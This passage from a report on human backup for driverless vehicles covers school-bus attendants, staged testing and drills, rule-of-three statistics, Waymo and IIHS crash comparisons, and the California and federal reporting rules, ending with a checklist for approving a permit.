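The contract should state whether the attendant has to watch the road. If the operator expects the attendant to notice hazards the system misses and stop the bus, the attendant is doing a supervising driver's job, and attention fades in that job even without children to look after. An authority can check whether the operator relies on the attendant in this way by asking it to remove from its safety argument every case in which the attendant prevents a collision. If the bus is no longer safe enough without those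 cases, it needs a proper safety driver.

Training should cover first aid, seizures, securing wheelchairs, managing behaviour and watching traffic at the kerb. It should end with practical tests, such as finding a child who is missing from the count or dealing with an injury while the other children are frightened. South Korea requires operators, drivers and accompanying adults on children's buses to take safety training every two years, according to Break News (2026). That is a reasonable minimum frequency. HopSkipDrive's checks on its drivers, which include fingerprinting and education in neurodivergence, would also suit attendants.

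The most useful control would be a departure button. The bus should stay at each stop until the attendant has counted the children, checked that nobody is near the wheels and pressed the button. If the attendant is distracted or ill, the bus then stays at the stop, whereas with only a stop button it would leave unless someone reacted in time.

The attendant also needs a stop button in case a child is caught in a door or a fire starts on board. Pressing it while the bus is moving should normally bring the bus to a smooth stop clear of junctions and railway crossings, and a separate emergency setting should stop it immediately. Hard braking can injure passengers even at low speed. In February 2020, NHTSA stopped EasyMile shuttles in ten states from carrying passengers after one in Columbus, Ohio, braked suddenly and a passenger fell from a seat. Every child should therefore wear a seat belt,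 and the attendant should move about as little as possible while the bus is moving.

The attendant should have a direct voice line to the remote centre and a portable handset that works outside the bus. The attendant also needs a separate phone in case the vehicle loses its connection. Pupils need a simple way to call for help if the attendant collapses. Tremoulet's team found that children wanted to speak to the vehicle, and proposed teaching them a set of spoken commands. A large button that connects them to a person would be easier for a frightened child to use.

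The attendant and pupils should practise an evacuation before the service starts and again each term. If each child takes two seconds to get through a door, 40 children need 80 seconds with one door and about 40 seconds with two. The drill should use children of the right ages and include any who cannot walk out. In at least one drill, the attendant should play the casualty from the start, so that older pupils learn to open the doors and lead the others to a safe place. The remote centre also has to take part, because it must keep the bus still while children are in front of it.

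Limits on the attendant's authority should be simple enough to remember under pressure:

- The attendant may hold the bus, stop it, order an evacuation and call 911 without asking anyone.
- The attendant may refuse to hand a child to an adult who is not on the list. The child then stays on board or goes to an agreed safe place with staff.
- The attendant may not change the route or send the bus through a red light or past a closure.
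- The remote worker may not move the bus while the attendant is holding it, except to escape an immediate danger such as an approaching train.

Pressure to keep to the timetable could weaken these rules. An attendant who holds the bus for a missing child delays everyone at later stops, and if the operator counts delays but not careful checks, staff will learn to press the departure button too early. The operator should record why an attendant held the bus and never penalise a hold made in good faith.

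## Testing whether the human backup works

An operator's plans can include trained attendants, a staffed remote centre and a hotline, and one of its cars can still block a junction for an hour. Whoever approves the service therefore needs to see tests of the staff as well as the software. The tests should start where a mistake can't hurt anyone and move towards real traffic, and the operator should pass each one before starting the next.

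### From the simulator to the street

Simulator and track trials come first. They can reveal signals that people misunderstand, and they are better for comparing designs than for predicting how customers will respond. At this stage, an operator can also test remote workers by showing them recordings of real requests whose correct answers it already knows.

The approver should check who took part and what they knew. In a simulator experiment with 57 drivers, Liang and colleagues accepted only people who could drive without glasses, because participants had to wear an eye tracker. They triggered every request on a straight road to reduce simulator sickness, and told the drivers to take over immediately. These choices were sensible for research, but many of a carmaker's customers wear glasses and may have to take over on bends. A test track adds real speed and braking but allows fewer scenarios.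 It is the right place to test what the car does when nobody responds.

Next, testers should deliberately cause failures, such as by cutting the data link, delaying the video, covering a camera or having a remote worker give a wrong answer. On a closed track, for example, a worker could answer "No" when the car sends a question about a dummy school bus with its stop arm out. If the car sets off, the software has no effective check on that answer. These tests can also show that two safeguards depend on the same thing, such as when a hotline and a fleet share one mobile network.

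Testers can inject only the faults that someone has thought of. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2021 crash involving a test car from the Chinese developer Pony.ai. A diagnostic function wrongly flagged a tiny rounding difference as a position error and switched off the automated system. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, less time than many drivers need to take over.

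Unannounced drills test the staff who happen to be on duty. An observer might ring the emergency line at three on a Sunday morning, or have a police officer stop a car in a side street and ask for help moving it. A dispatch supervisor has to know about the drill so it doesn't draw a crew away from a real emergency.

Some drills must create a surge of calls. During the San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times, including the call that was on hold for nearly an hour. Thirty test calls in ten minutes might have exposed the problem, which a single call on a quiet afternoon would probably have missed. Even a good drill cannot reproduce the noise and fear of a real shooting or fire.

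Road trials with a safety driver at the wheel come next. They reveal situations that nobody had listed and show how often the software needs help in ordinary traffic. But a good safety driver hides weaknesses in the remote backup by braking before a wrong answer can do harm. The operator should therefore record every remote answer and work out, usually in simulation, what the car would have done without the driver.

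Monitoring in service is the only test with real customers, tired staff and the full workload. It can reveal gradual changes, such as slower answers as the fleet grows, and failures too rare to appear in a trial. But the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. An operator may also never notice a wrong answer that caused no crash, so somebody outside the operations team should recheck a random sample of answers against the full video every week.

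The fleet should start small and grow in steps. California's 2026 rules make this easier to enforce, because the state's DMV can now reduce a company's fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a person in the car. Previously it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

### What to measure

The operator should write down its pass marks before the tests begin, since almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

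| Measure | How to count it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest takeovers | The times that 95% and 99% of drivers achieve, next to the mean; first takeovers separately | Giving only the mean |
| Unanswered requests | Every request that a driver or remote worker did not answer in time | Dropping them because they have no response time |
| Wrong remote answers | A random audit against the full recording, with a wrong "go" counted separately from a wrong "wait" | Counting only answers that led to a complaint or crash |
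| Time to reach a person | From the first ring until the caller has someone who can see the car's situation and act | Stopping the clock at a recorded greeting |
| Time to clear a blocked road | From the moment the car blocks the road until traffic can pass | Starting the clock when the company picks up |
| Repeat failures after a fix | Failures of the same kind since the update, per mile and per encounter | Treating each one as a new problem |

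The last measure must account for the number of encounters because a company can reduce its failures by avoiding the situation. Avoidance may be right, but it does not show that the repair works. As with Waymo's freeway recall, the approver also needs results on layouts the engineers did not use.

### The rule of three

The failure rate can be above zero even if a test finds no failures. The rule of three gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result.

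Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

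If an auditor checks 1,000 remote answers and finds none wrong, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 wrong answers a day in a service that gives 10,000. The true number may be far lower, but the audit cannot show that. To lower the upper limit to one wrong answer a day, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 answers and find none wrong.

One wrong answer in the sample raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. If an operator discards the only error as atypical, the bound falls by more than a third.

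If one request in 500 concerns a school bus, a random audit of 1,000 answers will include about two such requests, too few to estimate how often staff answer them wrongly. The auditor should draw a separate, larger sample of the questions where a wrong answer could kill someone.

The 57 drivers in the simulator experiment completed hundreds of takeovers without a crash. But if some people are much worse than others at taking over, the number of drivers matters more than the number of takeovers. With 57 drivers and no crashes, up to about 5% of drivers might still crash at least once in nine such takeovers. By the same arithmetic, a trial of slow responses needs about 300 drivers to have a 95% chance of including even one from the slowest 1%.

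California now requires 50,000 test miles with a driver before it issues a driverless permit for an ordinary car, and 500,000 for a heavy truck. A car that covered all 50,000 miles without a dangerous failure could still have a rate of 60 such failures per million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, would average 240 dangerous failures a week. The requirement keeps out beginners, but meeting it does not show that a service is safe.

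### The RAND estimate, ten years on

Fatal crashes are the hardest case to test because they are so rare. In 2016 RAND, an American research institute, asked whether developers could show by test driving alone that their cars were as safe as human drivers. Human driving in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that result at the time.

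At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. Driverless Future objected that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes makes the required distance slightly longer.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at its pace that year it would have passed the 275 million miles required by RAND's test in July. But it has not passed the test, which requires driving that distance without a death. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a Tesla going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and killed someone in one of them, which then bumped an empty Waymo. The Waymo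 did nothing wrong, but human crash statistics also include blameless vehicles. Counting this crash raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The human crash rate also needs to come from the same kinds of roads. Waymo's figures leave out freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile. On ordinary streets in four of its urban areas, human-driven vehicles were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, judging by counts from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Driving 136 million miles without a fatal crash would have been enough to show a lower rate than that.

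In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange from December 2025, Koopman called the RAND paper dated and said researchers had since explored many limits to such calculations. One limit is that the software, the cars and the cities have changed during the 271 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

### How often robotaxis crash

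There is now plenty of data on less severe crashes. The most useful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines*, a study for the IIHS by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). They examined 736 crashes of automated vehicles and kept the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo without a driver.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
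| Driverless distance | About 50 million miles, 2021 to 2024 | 271.3 million miles, to June 2026 |
| Human comparison group | All drivers on ordinary streets in the same four urban areas | All drivers on ordinary streets in five areas, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives |
| Crashes a person would report to police | 68% fewer (60% to 75%) | – |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer (68% to 89%) | 82% fewer (79% to 85%) |
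| Crashes with serious injury or death | – | 95% fewer (85% to 99%) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. The Waymo ranges are approximate. They are calculated from its published rates and mileage and ignore uncertainty in the human rate. The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

The two sources find similar percentage reductions in injury crashes but use different rates. IIHS puts the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 3.77 because it adds an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police and gives more weight to dense districts, where crashes are common. Waymo also counts more of its own crashes, 0.67 per million miles compared with 0.28 in the IIHS study. Even comparing Waymo's higher count with the lower human rate would leave its cars with 55% fewer injury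 crashes.

Results for smaller groups are much less certain. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% above the human rate, but that was based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, a distance reported in Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The true rate could be from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. IIHS found a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists, based on three crashes. Over Waymo's longer record, its vehicles had nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65.

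About half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. When the car was empty, 81% of crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in an empty car, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys are also down by 82%. That is a good answer, although empty cars still add miles without moving a passenger.

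Critics also dispute comparisons with the average human driver, because that average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter standards. One is an attentive, unimpaired driver, which Waymo uses in some of its research. The other is Koopman's "careful and competent" driver, who also slows down for a chaotic school drop-off. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* argues that regulators should compare robotaxis with professional drivers.

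That report originally claimed that Waymo's rate of fatal and serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. The claim compared three Waymo crashes nationwide with 16 in the city, and one of the three was the bump at the red light in San Francisco. Without it, the two rates would have been about equal. The researchers later retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). It is still fair to compare a taxi service with professional drivers, but nobody has yet done so properly.

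In January 2026 the transport writer David Zipper argued that the public still did not know whether robotaxis were safer than human drivers (*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who saw no obvious crash data that Waymo was withholding but agreed that more outsiders should do the analysis. Zipper's doubt is now hard to sustain about Waymo's crashes in general on ordinary city streets. It remains reasonable about deaths, freeways and every other company, since none of the others publishes comparable mileage.

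### What a good average leaves out

A low crash rate reflects the software, the human backup and other drivers' reactions together. Most miles involve no request for help, so the backup could be poor without raising the rate much.

Suppose a remote centre gives 30 wrong answers a day, or almost 11,000 a year, and one in 5,000 of them leads to an injury. That adds about two injury crashes a year. A fleet driving 200 million miles a year at Waymo's injury-crash rate would have about 134 anyway, and chance alone could easily change that number by ten or more, so nobody could detect the two extra crashes in the total.

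Crash comparisons also leave out backup failures in which nobody hits anything, such as passing a school bus or blocking an ambulance. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which another road user or object made contact with its car, so it leaves out a collision between two drivers swerving around a stopped Waymo. Waymo excludes these crashes because human crash data do not count vehicles that nobody touched. The exclusion is fair for comparing drivers but doesn't help in judging where a car stops.

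The figures are somewhat reassuring about stopping. IIHS found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven vehicles, though the uncertainty interval narrowly includes no difference.

Koopman says robotaxis may be safer overall yet still behave unsafely in particular ways, such as endangering schoolchildren. He considers Waymo's claims overstated and expects the public to judge robotaxis incident by incident. An approver should look at both the overall crash rate and particular unsafe behaviour. The overall rate puts an upper limit on the injuries a poor backup could be causing, and indicates what the public might lose if the service stopped. On Waymo's figures, its cars have about 12 fewer injury crashes than human drivers over four million miles, roughly a week's driving in February. Suspending the service for a week would add fewer injury crashes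 than that, because the cars drive some of those miles empty and some riders would take a bus.

When the backup fails in only one kind of place, a narrow restriction is usually better than a general ban. For example, keeping robotaxis away from schools at pick-up time would protect the children and preserve most of the benefit. But if the remote centre cannot cope with a surge, the whole fleet is affected, and the regulator should limit the fleet's size until the centre can cope.

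### Disengagement reports

For years, California required companies to report how far their test cars drove and how often the automation disengaged, either because it failed or because the safety driver had to take over. The requirement never applied to commercial services. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) announced the latest reports, which cover more than nine million miles up to November 2025.

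The number of disengagements depends heavily on the safety driver, so it doesn't directly measure how much a car needs people. Suppose one company tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, and they do so 20 times in 10,000 miles. Another tells its drivers to wait, and they take over five times over the same distance. The second company's record looks four times better, though its drivers take more risks. A company that wants a low count therefore has a reason to encourage waiting.

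Companies complained that they had to report routine and precautionary interventions. The California DMV accepted the complaint and dropped the reports in April 2026 because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must now report total miles, system failures that made a test driver take over, cases where a driverless car became immobilised, and hard braking by test cars on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more.

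The immobilisation reports make the human backup easier to judge. They record how many minutes the car stood still, what staff tried, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on a railway track. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A robotaxi that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on after an answer from remote staff does not count. Many of the 1,593 long stops during the blackout would probably not have counted. The reports also don't cover wrong answers from remote staff, so a regulator has to ask separately for data on these answers and on the stops that don't count.

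### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance is on, or within 30 seconds of its use. The reports make it much harder for a company to hide a serious crash, and both comparisons above depend on them.

The crash records are less useful for finding out whether the human backup worked. The IIHS researchers began with 1,692 records, which described only 977 separate incidents. Companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the written accounts. The database has no mileage and does not distinguish a remote driver from a remote assistant. Teoh and colleagues recommend one clear record per crash, compulsory reporting of mileage by month and place, and a statement of whether software, a person in the car or a remote driver was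 in control just before impact. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, says the present system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

NHTSA raised the reporting thresholds in June 2025, so a fall in reported crashes after that date may not mean the cars got safer. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* objects that companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a car was towed. Reports of such crashes could show where drivers failed to take over. NHTSA says it wants less paperwork and more focus on safety-critical information, according to Truck Driver News' *Automated Vehicles Face New Crash Reporting Review*. In May 2026 the agency was seeking to renew the reporting programme for three years.

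The old thresholds produced many trivial reports, and IIHS discarded 78% of the crashes it examined as too minor. But a regulator assessing human backup also needs reports of some events that cause no damage, such as a vehicle passing a stopped school bus. A permit can require those reports even if federal rules do not.

### Acceptance checklist

The numbers are suggested starting points, which an approver can tighten for a larger fleet or more vulnerable passengers.

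Refuse driverless or eyes-off operation unless:

- The operator has listed the situations its vehicle cannot handle and, for each, who notices, who acts and how long they have.
- For a Level 3 car, at least 300 drivers have faced their first takeover request in a trial, and the results include everyone who did not respond.
- The vehicle avoided a collision in every planned test in which nobody responded.
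- The vehicle stayed where it was when testers gave it a wrong "go" at a school bus, a crash scene and a closed lane.
- An independent auditor found no dangerous error in 3,000 high-risk remote answers, which puts the bound at 0.1%.
- Someone who could see the car's situation and act answered each of 100 unannounced calls within 30 seconds, including calls during a simulated blackout.
- Staff or first responders cleared a blocked street within three minutes with the driving software switched off.
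- Local police, fire and ambulance crews have practised on the actual vehicle.

Make these conditions of the permit:

- The fleet starts small, and each expansion needs fresh results at the new workload.
- Every month the operator reports its miles, unanswered requests, wrong answers, longest waits and all stops of two minutes or more in a live lane.
- It reports traffic violations near children and emergency scenes even when nobody is hurt.
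- A major change to the software, the remote centre or its staffing triggers new tests of whatever it affects.
- If a failure recurs after a fix, the operator withdraws from that condition the same day and returns only after outsiders have tested the new fix on unfamiliar scenes.
- A named official can restrict or stop the service at any hour, and the operator has shown in a drill that it can carry out the order.
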